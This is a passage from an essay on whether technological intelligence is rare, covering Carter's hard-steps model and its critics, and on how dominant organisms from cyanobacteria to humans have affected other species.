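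In Inference's *A Lonely Universe*, the astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver doubts that this kind of repetition tells us much about life elsewhere. Eyes and wings evolved many times, but only among eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus. He takes this as a sign that eukaryotes inherited some basic equipment that made these traits possible. The same goes for intelligence, since crows and octopuses both inherited nerve cells and muscles from early animals. Their similarity is therefore good evidence about planets with animals, but much weaker evidence about other planets.

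We also don't know how often intelligence leads to technology. Of the eight groups, only the apes have produced a technological species, and they should be left out because we wouldn't exist to count the groups if none had. The other seven have all failed to produce one. If each group independently had a one-in-three chance, all seven would fail only about 6 percent of the time, so the chance is probably lower than one in three. If it were one in ten, all seven would fail about half the time, and if it were one in a million, they almost always would. Seven failures are too few to distinguish between one in ten and one in a million. Some of these groups might also produce a technological species if they had another 50 million years, although octopuses would have to do so without fire because they live underwater.

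### Mayr and Sagan

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues summarise a debate on this question that the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan held in *Bioastronomy News* in 1995. Mayr thought the search for signals from other civilisations would probably fail. He argued that of the some 50 billion species that have lived on Earth, only humans evolved the kind of intelligence needed to build radio telescopes, so such intelligence must be very unlikely to evolve.

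Sagan replied that there may be so many possible routes to intelligence that evolution is likely to find one, even if each is very unlikely. He also argued that if we can legitimately extrapolate from Earth, we should expect Earth to be an average planet, and it has intelligent life. If we can't, Mayr's argument fails too.

Mayr's figure is a rate per species, but the search for signals depends on how many planets produce a technological species, so the figure is less damaging to the search than it looks. If every species had an independent one-in-50-billion chance of becoming technological, a planet with 50 billion species would produce one on average, and would have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. The 50 billion species also shouldn't be counted as 50 billion separate attempts, because most were never close to building a telescope, and closely related species share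 most of the traits that would help or hinder them.

Sagan's dilemma fails because people can only have this debate on a planet where intelligence evolved, which is an observation selection effect. They would find one technological species, their own, whether such species arise on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion. To make progress, we need evidence that would look different in the two cases. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that the timing of human evolution was such evidence.

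### Carter's hard steps

Carter noticed that the time humans took to evolve is similar to the lifetime of the Sun, though the two seem unrelated. Humans appeared when Earth was about 4.6 billion years old, and the Sun burns steadily for about 10 billion years in all. Biological processes set the pace of evolution and nuclear physics sets the lifetime of the Sun, so either period could easily have been thousands of times as long as the other.

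He then asked how long evolution would take on average to produce observers on a planet like Earth if the planet lasted forever. If the average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, observers should have appeared when Earth was young, but they didn't. An average close to the Sun's lifetime would be an unexplained coincidence. If the average were much longer, nearly all planets would run out of time before producing observers. On the few lucky exceptions, observers would most likely appear after a large part of the available time had passed, much as humans did. Carter preferred this explanation and concluded that observers are extremely rare.

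By analogy, suppose a three-hour exam includes a problem that takes the average student five minutes. Anyone who solves it will almost certainly do so early. If the problem would instead take the average student a hundred years, hardly anyone will solve it, and the few who do will have found the answer by luck, at a random point in the three hours. Their average time will be an hour and a half, which depends on the length of the exam and hardly at all on the difficulty of the problem.

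Carter suggested that the delay came from one or more hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) he describes these as transitions that would be likely given unlimited time but are improbable in the time available. An easy step happens quickly enough to ignore. Mills and colleagues surveyed researchers' proposed lists of hard steps and found five especially popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotic cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. As far as biologists can tell, each happened only once.

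### How much time should be left?

The model also predicts how much habitable time should remain when observers appear. Suppose that *n* hard steps must happen in a fixed order within a habitable window of length *T*. Once the previous step has happened, each step has a constant chance λ per unit of time, and "hard" means that λ*T* is far below 1. The chance that a step happens in a short interval is then λ times the length of that interval. This chance is almost the same after a long wait, because the step is so unlikely to have happened already.

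Any particular set of *n* moments, in the right order, is therefore about as likely as any other. Adding up all the ordered sets that finish by time *t* gives:

P(all *n* steps by time *t*) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × *t*ⁿ/*n*!

Observers exist only where all the steps happened by time *T*, so we need to divide this by the same expression with *T* in place of *t*. The λs and the factorial cancel, which leaves:

P(all *n* steps by time *t*, given success by *T*) ≈ (*t*/*T*)ⁿ

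The average finishing time under this distribution is *nT*/(*n* + 1). Subtracting it from *T* gives the expected time left over:

expected time left = *T*/(*n* + 1)

The same result follows without calculus. If *n* darts land at random on a line of length *T*, they cut it into *n* + 1 pieces. By symmetry, each piece has the same average length, *T*/(*n* + 1). The first piece is the wait before the first hard step, and the last piece is the time left after the last step.

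Suppose Earth's habitable window is 5.5 billion years long, with 1 billion years left before the brightening Sun makes the planet unsuitable for complex life. Then *n* + 1 is 5.5 and *n* is 4.5, which suggests four or five hard steps. Four steps would leave 1.1 billion years on average, and five would leave about 0.9 billion. Carter's original estimate of one or two was lower because he assumed that life could continue until the Sun left its stable phase, about 5 billion years from now. With a window of 10 billion years and half of it left, the formula gives one step. Later climate models implied a shorter window, which raised the estimate. Watson's (2008) best guess was four, and Carter's later estimate was five or six.

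These estimates are much less certain than they sound, because a single leftover period can easily be longer or shorter than average. The table shows how well different numbers of steps fit the 5.5-billion-year window. The last column gives the probability of having about 1 billion years left, relative to the probability with only one hard step.

| Hard steps | Expected time left (billion years) | Relative probability of about 1 billion years left |
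|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 0.42 | 1.3 |

Five steps fit the leftover time only about twice as well as one step. The calculation also assumes that the steps came in a fixed order, that the chance of each was constant over time, and that the end of the window did not depend on biology. Above all, it assumes that there were hard steps at all.

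Because the λs cancel, all hard steps take about the same time on average in the histories that succeed, however much they differ in difficulty. Imagine two steps with average waits of 500 billion and 50 trillion years. On the rare planets where both happen within 5.5 billion years, each takes about 1.8 billion years on average. Similarly, someone who wins a lottery this year is as likely to win in March as in October, whether the odds were one in a thousand or one in a billion. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, used this result to develop tests based on timing.

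Hanson pointed out that the early appearance of life on Earth is weaker evidence than many people suppose that life starts easily. Life seems to have begun within about 400 million years of becoming possible. If five hard steps were all completed in a 5.5-billion-year window, the first would happen that soon about 31 percent of the time, even if the origin of life were extraordinarily unlikely.

The same reasoning makes it doubtful that the change from apes to humans was a hard step by itself. Large-brained apes and monkeys go back less than 20 million years, and in the five-step model, the chance that a given hard step takes so little time is under 2 percent. If we count from the first animals, roughly 600 million years ago, the wait is quite ordinary for a hard step. But that step would cover the whole evolution of intelligence, and the eight groups are evidence that much of that process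 was not especially difficult. The chance of completing the step was probably not constant either, because as animals diversified, more lineages had brains large enough to serve as a starting point.

### How hard were the steps?

Carter's formula assumes that the steps were hard but doesn't show how hard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate the difficulty from the dates of four transitions: the origin of life, eukaryotic cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. In their main four-step case, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes 1.8 billion and sex 1.2 billion. Intelligence appeared roughly now, 1 billion years before Earth stops being habitable. They repeated the analysis with other dates because the fossil evidence is uncertain.

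They started with a prior for each transition's average waiting time. It ranged from 10⁻¹⁴ billion years, which is about five minutes and roughly how fast bacteria can divide, to 10¹⁰ billion years. They gave every factor of ten the same weight, so an average wait of 1 to 10 billion years was as likely as one of 100 to 1,000 billion. This is a standard way to express ignorance about even the order of magnitude. The prior gives each transition about a 39 percent chance of having an average wait longer than Earth's habitable lifetime, before considering any evidence.

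They then calculated how well each combination of waiting times fits the dates, and divided by the probability that the whole sequence would finish before the window closed. This corrects for the fact that only planets where the sequence finishes in time have anyone to study their fossils. A long wait is still strong evidence against a fast rate. If a transition happens every 100 million years on average, the chance of waiting a billion years or more is about one in 22,000. But after the correction, the dates don't count against very slow rates. Given that the sequence finished in time, average waits of a trillion years and of a trillion trillion years fit the dates equally well.

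Before the team added the dates, the four-step prior gave an 18 percent probability to combinations of waiting times with a better than 1 percent chance of producing intelligence in time. The dates reduced this to 0.03 percent. About 89 percent of the probability then went to combinations with a chance below one in 10²⁴. The team uses 10²⁴ as the number of stars in the observable universe, so if intelligence elsewhere needs similar transitions, humans may well be alone in it.

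The dates alone cannot justify such an extreme conclusion. They make fast transitions implausible, but the prior determines how the remaining probability is divided between slow and extremely slow ones. The team acknowledges this and calculates how much the prior would have to change. If there were three transitions and the average wait for each were capped at 40 billion years, 10 percent of the probability would go to combinations of average waits that gave a better than one-in-ten chance of success. The team considers that cap unreasonably low because some transitions may have needed many rare events to coincide.

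To show how long a blind search can take, they describe a protein of 300 links, which has more than 10²⁸⁵ possible shapes. Trying them at random would take far longer than the age of the universe, yet most real proteins fold within seconds, because natural selection has favoured sequences that are guided to the right shape. The team argues that no such selection existed before life began. This is a good reason to accept that life could take a very long time to originate, but a weaker one for intelligence, because selection could favour partial progress towards it. The team suggests that human language might have needed a particular combination of mutations that were useless separately, but other researchers think it evolved gradually under selection, much as eyes did.

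Lineweaver, writing in Inference, objects instead that the calculation assumes intelligent life elsewhere has to pass through transitions like ours. He compares this to using the date of the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation, to estimate when it will happen on other planets. So a precise probability for "intelligence" may be the probability of only one route to it, and Sagan's point was that there could be many. This doesn't mean that intelligence is common, and Lineweaver himself thinks we shouldn't expect to find a trait elsewhere if it evolved in only one species.

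### Waiting for a suitable planet

Mills and colleagues think Carter was too quick to dismiss the possibility that intelligence evolves fairly easily. Carter saw no reason why observers should arrive long after evolution could have produced them. A geologist would see an obvious reason, since Earth was unfit for humans for most of its history.

Oxygen is the main example. Earth's atmosphere had almost none until between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, and the level settled near its present value only about 400 million years ago, roughly 91 percent of the way through the planet's history so far. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level. Open fires need about 88 percent, so for most of Earth's past even a very clever species could not have smelted metal. If humans could not have evolved until oxygen rose, their late arrival does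 not imply that they were improbable.

This explanation works better for humans than for the earlier transitions. By Mills and colleagues' own figures, eukaryotes could have lived with less than 1 percent of today's oxygen, a level that Earth may have reached by about 2.2 billion years ago. The oldest good evidence of eukaryotes dates from several hundred million years later. Nobody knows the minimum oxygen level for animals well enough to say whether they appeared soon after Earth reached it. Life and photosynthesis came before the oxygen, so the team explains their timing by other conditions, such as the formation of oceans and the cooling of the seas.

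If the rise of oxygen was itself unlikely, the improbability has only moved from biology to geology. Mills and colleagues argue that once photosynthetic bacteria were releasing oxygen, it was bound to build up in the air eventually. They accept that if this is wrong, a version of Carter's model with geological hard steps would still be viable, and that they have not disproved the original model.

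They also argue that a transition which seems to have happened only once need not be improbable, because it may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out. The chloroplasts of plants and algae descend from bacteria that a larger cell took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this event was unique, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had separately acquired its own photosynthetic bacteria only about 90 to 140 million years ago. Researchers know of just three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know it had existed.

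A transition can also happen only once because the first lineage to make it keeps others from following. For example, the first organisms to release oxygen may have outcompeted potential rivals before those rivals had perfected the chemistry. A successful lineage can even destroy the conditions in which it arose. Life filled the air with oxygen, and that oxygen would probably prevent life from arising again.

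Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, controlled fire and made ornaments, and they disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory. Researchers still dispute whether modern humans were the cause. If they were, ours is the only technological species today partly because of human dominance, and the absence of others is weak evidence about how hard it is to become one.

This convincingly explains why no second species has caught up with humans, but not why none came earlier. Animals lived on Earth for several hundred million years with no humans to hold them back. Mills and colleagues note that an industrial civilisation from that far back might have left almost no recognisable trace. But fossil brain cases make one unlikely. Troodontids, the dinosaurs with the largest brains for their size, were roughly similar to ostriches and chickens in this respect. So suitable environments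 alone don't explain why humans took almost 400 million years to appear after oxygen reached near-modern levels. The gradual growth of brains in many lineages is a plausible additional reason.

### Telling the models apart

Hanson, an economist, responded to an early version of the paper by Mills and colleagues in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and added a note in February 2025, after the final version came out. He grants that any one of the transitions might have waited for the right environment. But he finds it hard to believe that environmental delays would produce the whole pattern: major transitions spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, with gaps about as long as the time Earth will remain habitable. The hard-steps model predicts this pattern, which looks like a remarkable coincidence in the rival model.

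The even spacing is weaker support for hard steps than he implies. Mills and colleagues put the average gap between their five candidates at 0.84 billion years, with the longest only two or three times the shortest. Hard steps have equal gaps on average, but in any one history they fall at random, so the gaps are usually very uneven. Five random moments divide a window into six gaps. The shortest gap averages a sixth of the mean length, and the longest about two and a half times the mean. The real gaps are more regular than the model would normally produce, but the dates are rough and researchers chose the candidates in hindsight, so this doesn't refute the model.

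Hanson's other objection is that nobody has seen any sign of life beyond Earth. In Overcoming Bias he estimates that civilisations visible from far away arise about once per million galaxies. If Earth-like planets regularly produce technological species, something else must nearly always stop those species from spreading, and he faults Mills and colleagues for not discussing what that might be. They find the lack of evidence less puzzling, because astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the sky and of the possible signals. The strength of Hanson's objection therefore depends largely on whether we would notice an advanced civilisation without a thorough search.

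The two models can also be combined. Hanson notes that if there was a single hard step, Carter's formula applies to the habitable window minus the time spent waiting for suitable conditions. Suppose that humans became possible 400 million years ago, when oxygen levelled off, and will remain possible for another billion years. The relevant window is then 1.4 billion years. One hard step would leave 0.7 billion years on average, less than the billion that remain. The leftover time is therefore not evidence for several hard steps since oxygen levelled off, and is compatible with there having been none.

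Frequent catastrophes may have delayed intelligence by setting evolution back, as some researchers have proposed, but they did not necessarily do so. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends Carter's model to include disasters that undo a transition. As the title indicates, disasters can sometimes speed up an unlikely transition.

Several kinds of evidence would help decide between hard steps and environmental delays. The most direct would be a second origin of something that seems to have happened only once, such as microbes unrelated to all other known life. Microbes on Mars would count only if they had started independently, because rocks have carried material between Mars and Earth. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a second case of a transition would rule out extremely long average waits for it. Evidence that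 life began within about 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would have a similar effect.

If laboratory experiments revealed an easy route from simple molecules to living cells, the origin of life would no longer be a good candidate for a hard step. Geologists could also estimate how long each transition took to happen once Earth had the conditions it required. Short delays would favour Mills and colleagues, while repeated delays of hundreds of millions of years would favour Carter.

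Small, dim stars called red dwarfs offer another test, because they can burn for about a trillion years. If their planets were as suitable for life as Earth, hard steps would have far more time to happen there, and most observers should orbit a red dwarf. Humans don't, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes these planets less habitable than Earth by a factor of more than 10,000. Evidence that red dwarf planets are well suited to life would count against their model.

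Telescopes may eventually provide the best test, by measuring the atmospheres of many Earth-like planets. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life should be rare. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis is the hard step, many planets should have simple life but few should have much oxygen. Mills and colleagues expect atmospheres to depend on a planet's age, with oxygen common on planets that are old enough. Finding that pattern would rule out some of the main candidates for hard steps, but it would not show that any of those planets had animals, let alone a species like ours.

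## What did earlier dominant organisms do to the rest of life?

Other organisms produced the oxygen that humans breathe, and its release may have killed much of what was alive at the time. Since then, several other groups have come to control a large share of the planet's energy or living matter, and scientists have blamed some of them for widespread extinctions. The evidence is strongest for mammals on islands, a small and recent case, and much weaker for events hundreds of millions of years ago.

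### Cyanobacteria

Cyanobacteria are microbes that use sunlight to make food from carbon dioxide and water. Some older microbes also lived on sunlight, but they needed scarcer ingredients such as hydrogen gas. Water was available almost everywhere, which gave cyanobacteria a huge advantage. They release oxygen as waste. According to *Adaptation to life on land at high O2*, all life before this began was anaerobic, meaning it lived without oxygen.

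Kasting and Ji (2025), in *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth*, cite genetic evidence that the common ancestor of living cyanobacteria existed about 3.2 billion years ago, give or take 300 million years. The oxygen they released took much longer to build up in the air, because other gases reacted with it. Kasting and Ji calculate that oxygen escaping from a productive patch of sea would have lasted only about four hours. The level rose between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, in the Great Oxidation Event. Estimates for the long period that followed range from a ten-thousandth to a tenth of today's level, and Kasting and Ji prefer a tenth.

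Oxygen reacts with the contents of cells and can kill organisms that have no defence against it. Biologists think it caused a large-scale extinction of anaerobic life, as *Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity* notes, but nobody has a list of the organisms that died out. Some of the evidence comes from living microbes at a modern site described in *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue*, where oxygen-free, sulphur-rich surroundings contain a far more diverse community than the oxygen-exposed water does. This may show how oxygen restricted ancient lineages, though any lineage found there today did not go extinct.

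Anaerobes remain widespread. *Rational engineering of facultative anaerobiosis enables commensal survival in the oxygenated gut* gives the example of the mammalian gut, where the cells of the intestinal wall use up oxygen, which keeps conditions suitable for anaerobes. Anaerobic life lost most of the planet's surface, but the number of species it lost is unknown because microbes leave few recognisable fossils. Stanford University's *Ancient die-off greater than the dinosaur extinction* reports chemical evidence of an enormous loss of microbes when oxygen fell again a few hundred million years later, though the fossil record contains no trace of it.

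Oxygen may also have frozen the planet. Methane is a strong greenhouse gas, and oxygen helps to destroy it. If a gas enters the air at a steady rate, the amount in the air settles at:

amount = rate of entry × average time in the air

Methane now lasts about ten years in the air and makes up about 1.8 parts per million of it. Before oxygen built up, Kasting and Ji say, methane would have lasted 1,000 to 10,000 years. If it had entered the air at today's rate, it would have reached 180 to 1,800 parts per million. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 parts per million would have warmed the early Earth by 6 to 12°C, when the Sun was much dimmer than it is now. If rising oxygen removed most of this methane, the temperature could have dropped too fast for the slow geological processes that regulate carbon dioxide to correct. Ice might then have spread almost to the equator.

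The timing partly fits. Harada, Miura and colleagues (2025), in *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans*, cite rocks from northern Europe which suggest that oxygen had begun to rise before the first of three or four great glaciations, about 2.4 billion years ago. Oxygen then fell before the second. In their own model, global glaciation also causes oxygen to rise over the next one to ten million years, because the intensely warm climate that follows washes nutrients into the sea and increases photosynthesis.

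A more basic problem is that in some models, methane was only about one part per million just before the Great Oxidation Event, so losing it would hardly have mattered. Kasting and Ji reply that these models are hard to reconcile with evidence that the air was rich in hydrogen or methane. *Extreme sensitivity in Snowball Earth formation to mountains on PaleoProterozoic supercontinents* suggests that the weathering of fresh volcanic rock as a continent split apart may also have contributed. The link between oxygen and the ice is plausible, but it depends on how much methane was in the air, which nobody has measured.

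Oxygen lets organisms extract far more energy from food, and it forms the ozone layer, which blocks much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. Garcia-Pichel, Lombard and colleagues (2019) note in *Timing the Evolutionary Advent of Cyanobacteria and the Later Great Oxidation Event* that oxygen is toxic to all life but allowed animals to flourish. Animals did not appear until about 1.8 billion years after oxygen began to accumulate.

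### Burrowing animals and the Ediacarans

The Ediacarans were among the first large, complex organisms. Their fossils appear from about 574 million years ago. Many looked like fronds, discs or quilts, and most had soft bodies and stayed in one place on the sea floor. Almost all had disappeared by about 539 million years ago, around the start of the Cambrian period, when most major groups of modern animals appear in the fossil record.

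One explanation, known as biotic replacement, is that newer animals ruined the Ediacarans' surroundings. These animals could burrow, graze and filter food from the water. They may have broken up the mats of microbes that covered the sea floor, stirred up sediment, eaten the Ediacarans or competed with them.

Competition can eliminate a species without any attack. According to the principle of competitive exclusion, two species limited by the same resource and using it in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely in stable conditions. Suppose one species needs 5 units of food per litre of water to keep its numbers steady, and another needs only 3. The second will keep multiplying until it has reduced the food to 3 units, by which point the first is dying faster than it reproduces. In the 1930s the biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, on the same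 food. Each did well alone, but when he put them together one died out. A third species coexisted with the loser by feeding in a different part of the tube.

There is some evidence for biotic replacement. *Increase in metazoan ecosystem engineering prior to the Ediacaran–Cambrian boundary* measured how much animals had disturbed the sea floor in what is now Namibia and found a large increase before the Cambrian began. However, *Sediment disturbance by Ediacaran bulldozers and the roots of the Cambrian explosion* points out that such animals probably lived alongside the Ediacarans for almost 20 million years without doing them much harm.

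*Causes and consequences of end-Ediacaran extinction* (Darroch, Smith and colleagues, 2023) argues that biotic replacement predicts a long overlap between old and new organisms, because new behaviour has to evolve and spread before it can transform the sea floor. This is reasonable, but such a long overlap makes simple competition for the same food unlikely. The paper also acknowledges that microbial mats survived into the Cambrian, and that the frond-shaped Ediacarans, which may have depended on the mats most, were among the last to disappear.

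It isn't even certain that there was a sudden extinction. Darroch and colleagues calculate that 74 percent of genera (groups of closely related species) disappeared about 550 million years ago, and that 91 percent of the genera in the next set of fossils disappeared at the start of the Cambrian. But they warn that these figures are unreliable, partly because each set of fossils covers 10 to 15 million years.

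To illustrate the problem, suppose that 100 genera are alive at any time and each lasts 5 million years on average. Over 12 million years, about 240 will die out and be replaced. A palaeontologist who lumps the whole period together will find 340 genera, of which only 100 survive into the next period. That looks like an extinction of 71 percent, although nothing unusual happened. Steady turnover does not explain as well why several entire body plans disappeared at about the same time, which is the main reason Darroch and colleagues still suspect an extinction.

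Other researchers blame the environment. *Global marine redox changes drove the rise and fall of the Ediacara* attributes the Ediacarans' fate to swings in ocean oxygen. Doerrler, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Uranium Isotope Evidence for Persistent Global Ocean Anoxia Across the Ediacaran–Cambrian Transition*, tested this idea with rocks from Siberia. When much of the ocean lacks oxygen, sediments remove more of the heavy isotope uranium-238 from seawater, so limestone that forms from that water contains relatively less of it. The team found relatively little uranium-238 in rocks from before, during and after the Ediacarans' final disappearance, so neither a rise nor a fall in oxygen seems to have caused it. They suggest that a fall in sea level left immobile Ediacarans exposed to drying, salty water and large changes in temperature. If so, the new animals were not the main cause of the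 last losses, though the study offers little evidence about the earlier ones.

Whatever the cause, the animals that filled the Cambrian seas benefited most. At least one group of Ediacarans, the erniettomorphs, also did well for a time, keeping or increasing its number of genera after the first losses.

### Land plants

Plants found light and minerals on dry land, where they had few competitors. Their ancestors, green algae, moved ashore about 500 million years ago, and the first forests grew during the Devonian period, between about 419 and 359 million years ago. A series of marine extinctions occurred late in that period. Scientific American's *What Ancient Mass Extinctions Tell Us about the Future* describes one about 375 million years ago that destroyed the largest system of reefs in the history of life.

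Trees may have contributed to this by growing roots. Roots break up rock and help form soil, which releases nutrients such as phosphorus. Rivers carry some of these nutrients to the sea, where they feed blooms of algae. When the algae die, the microbes that decompose them use up the oxygen in the water, and animals suffocate. Fertiliser running off farmland has the same effect on a smaller scale today.

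Each step is well understood, but the connection to the Devonian extinctions is still a hypothesis. Geologists have good evidence that oxygen ran low in Devonian seas, but much less that forests were responsible. Forests spread gradually, whereas the extinctions came in pulses, so something else may have set off each pulse. Scientific American lists mountain building and faster rock weathering, alongside plants, as causes of the two oldest of the five largest extinctions, the second of which was the Devonian.

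If trees did cause the extinctions, the victims were reef-builders and other sea animals that had no direct contact with them. The benefits went mostly to life on land, including the insects and four-limbed vertebrates that later lived in forests. Plants also added to the supply of oxygen. Photosynthesis produces oxygen and decay consumes it, so oxygen accumulates only when dead plants are buried before they rot. As plants spread over the land and more of their carbon was buried, oxygen approached its modern level, which is about what open fires need.

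### Dinosaurs

Dinosaurs became dominant largely because of disasters they didn't cause. About 252 million years ago, vast eruptions in Siberia released so much carbon dioxide and methane that temperatures rose by about 12°C. The resulting extinction, the worst known, killed most of the large animals on land, and dinosaurs evolved during the recovery.

Dinosaurs still had to share the land with giant amphibians and many kinds of crocodile relatives. Then, about 201 million years ago, another series of eruptions covered some 8 million square kilometres with lava over 600,000 years. According to Scientific American, about 80 percent of complex life died out, including many of the dinosaurs' rivals. The eruptions caused the extinction, but palaeontologists still debate why dinosaurs survived it better than the crocodile relatives did.

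Dinosaurs may have affected other animals mainly by holding them back. Mammals appeared at roughly the same time as dinosaurs and stayed mostly small for well over 100 million years. They became large only after an asteroid killed all dinosaurs except some birds 66 million years ago. Dinosaurs probably ate small mammals and already occupied most of the ways of life open to large land animals, so competitive exclusion favoured the established group. The timing fits this explanation well, but the asteroid also killed other competitors and predators, so dinosaurs may not have been the only obstacle.

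Dinosaurs presumably drove many individual species extinct by eating them or taking their food, though fossils rarely show the cause of such an extinction. But dinosaurs caused no known mass extinction, and mammals lived under their dominance for longer than they have lived without it.

### Mammals on islands

Many birds on remote islands evolved where no mammals hunted on the ground. Some lost the ability to fly, and many nest on the ground or show little fear of predators. When people brought rats, cats and other mammals to these islands, the birds had few defences against hunting abilities that were ordinary on the mainland.

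Tim Blackburn and colleagues (2004), in *Avian Extinction and Mammalian Introductions on Oceanic Islands*, studied 220 islands and found that native bird species were more likely to have disappeared from islands where more species of predatory mammal had become established since European colonisation. The effect was stronger for birds found on only one or a few islands. However, the share of surviving bird species now under threat was not significantly related to the number of predator species.

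Blackburn and colleagues suspect that the last result arose because the most vulnerable birds had already gone, not because the predators are harmless. If cats reached an island with 20 bird species and wiped out the 8 that could not cope with them, a biologist who visited a century later would find 12 hardy species, few of them in danger. Judging the cats only by those 12 species would badly underestimate the damage.

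Islands with more introduced predators may also have had more settlers, hunters and farms, so a correlation cannot prove that the predators caused the losses. The histories of single islands are more convincing. Black rats reached Lord Howe Island, off eastern Australia, when a ship ran aground in 1918, and five kinds of native land bird disappeared within about a decade. This was far faster than in any of the older cases, and people witnessed it. The rats and cats clearly benefited, but new species have not had time to evolve and take advantage of the change.

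### Is harm the rule, and is it ever the aim?

These cases only partly support the idea that dominant organisms harm those already present. Introduced mammals clearly harmed other species, and cyanobacteria almost certainly did, although we can't count their victims. Burrowing animals and land plants may have caused harm too, while dinosaurs mostly seem to have kept others from expanding. The cases are also a biased sample, because scientists give particular attention to groups they associate with a catastrophe. Ants, for example, are dominant at their own scale, yet palaeontologists have not tied any mass extinction to their rise. A fair test would need a list of every group that became dominant, including those that did little damage as they rose.

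These cases better fit the claim that the harm is a side effect. Cyanobacteria gained nothing from poisoning anaerobes, nor did trees from suffocating reefs. Cyanobacteria even harmed themselves, since oxygen disables the enzyme that lets some of them use nitrogen from the air. But microbes and plants have no aims, so we can learn little from them about how an organism with aims would behave.

Cats are a better test, because a cat does aim to kill a bird, though not to exterminate the species. A predator that depends on a single kind of prey usually becomes rarer as the prey does, which gives the prey a chance to recover, but a predator with other food stays common. Suppose a colony of 1,000 birds would grow by 100 a year if left alone, and cats living mainly on rabbits take 150 a year. The colony shrinks by 50 in the first year and faster after that until the species dies out, because fewer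 birds raise fewer young while the rabbits keep the cats well fed.

So a dominant organism can destroy a species without being hostile to it, if it has little to lose by doing so. A lack of hostility therefore gives the weaker party little protection.

The benefits of the Great Oxidation Event mostly went to organisms that arrived later, so they don't cancel out these harms to earlier life, including the anaerobes at the surface of the sea. Some groups gained straight away, such as microbes that could already tolerate oxygen, but animals didn't benefit until more than a billion years later. Descriptions of the event as a good thing reflect an observation selection effect, because everyone who weighs up its harms and benefits breathes oxygen.

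### Counting species or groups

Humans are a single species, but most of these earlier organisms were large groups. There are hundreds of thousands of species of land plants, and dinosaur species came and went over more than 150 million years. A group's effects add up across all its species and all that time, so they can be enormous even if no single species had much influence. Members of a group also compete with and eat each other. Dinosaurs never shared a territory or a fate as a single species can, and a typical dinosaur species had no more control over the planet than a typical mammal species does now.

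Desmond and Ramsey add that comparing the success of organisms from different periods assumes success means the same thing in very different circumstances, which they think is generally false. Black rats and cats are each a single species, which makes them a closer match for humans in this respect. But they dominated islands, not continents, and arrived on human ships, so they are partly an example of human influence.

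The same distinction matters for the claim that no species before humans caused a mass extinction. Darroch and colleagues define a mass extinction as an unusually high rate of loss worldwide within a short time, currently taken to be about 100,000 years. They think the Ediacaran losses have so far been shown only to be global. The losses among anaerobes were probably global too, but nobody knows their rate or number. The late Devonian extinction is on the standard list of the five largest, so land plants are the best candidate for an earlier organism that caused a mass extinction.

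The claim may well be false if we count groups, but it is probably true if we count species, although the fossil record could hardly show that a single species of microbe or tree was responsible. The ability to make oxygen from water probably began in one lineage of microbes, and one could trace everything that followed to that lineage. But its descendants had split into many species long before oxygen built up in the air.

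Whichever standard we choose, we have to apply it to humans as well. Someone who blames "land plants" for the Devonian extinction should be willing to blame "apes" for the extinctions that humans have caused. Those extinctions have not yet matched the five largest mass extinctions in scale. Scientific American cites an estimate that reaching that scale would take between 300 and 12,000 years at the current rate.

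## What has human dominance done to other species?

Most of the largest land animals died out within the last 50,000 years, while modern humans were spreading around the world. Barnosky (2008), in *Megafauna biomass tradeoff as a driver of Quaternary and future extinctions*, estimated that half the species and two-thirds of the genera of mammal megafauna (those heavier than 44 kilograms) disappeared between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. The lost genera must have contained fewer species on average than the surviving ones, because a larger share of genera than of species disappeared.

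The largest animals were the most likely to die out. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) lists 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. The survivors are mostly elephants and rhinoceroses. The 46 that died out included giant ground sloths, a giant marsupial and many other relatives of the elephant. Very few small animals or plants died out on the continents over the same period, and no other extinction in the past 66 million years was so concentrated among large animals.

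The timing and severity varied from place to place. The table follows Svenning and colleagues.

| Region | Losses among large animals | When most died out |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia | Moderate | Spread over a very long period |
| Northern Eurasia | More severe | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago, depending on the area |
| North and South America | More severe still | From 20,000–15,000 to as late as 7,000–5,000 years ago |
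| Australia and New Guinea | Nearly total | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago |
| Madagascar and New Zealand | Total or nearly total | About 1,000 and 600 years ago |

Africa lost species of elephant, giant buffalo and giant warthog, but it kept far more of its large animals than the Americas or Australia. The usual explanation is that African animals evolved alongside human ancestors and had time to adapt as those ancestors became better hunters. Svenning and colleagues concede that nobody knows how the animals adapted, though heavily hunted animals today tend to become smaller and breed faster. Diseases and parasites that had evolved with humans may also have kept the number of hunters down.

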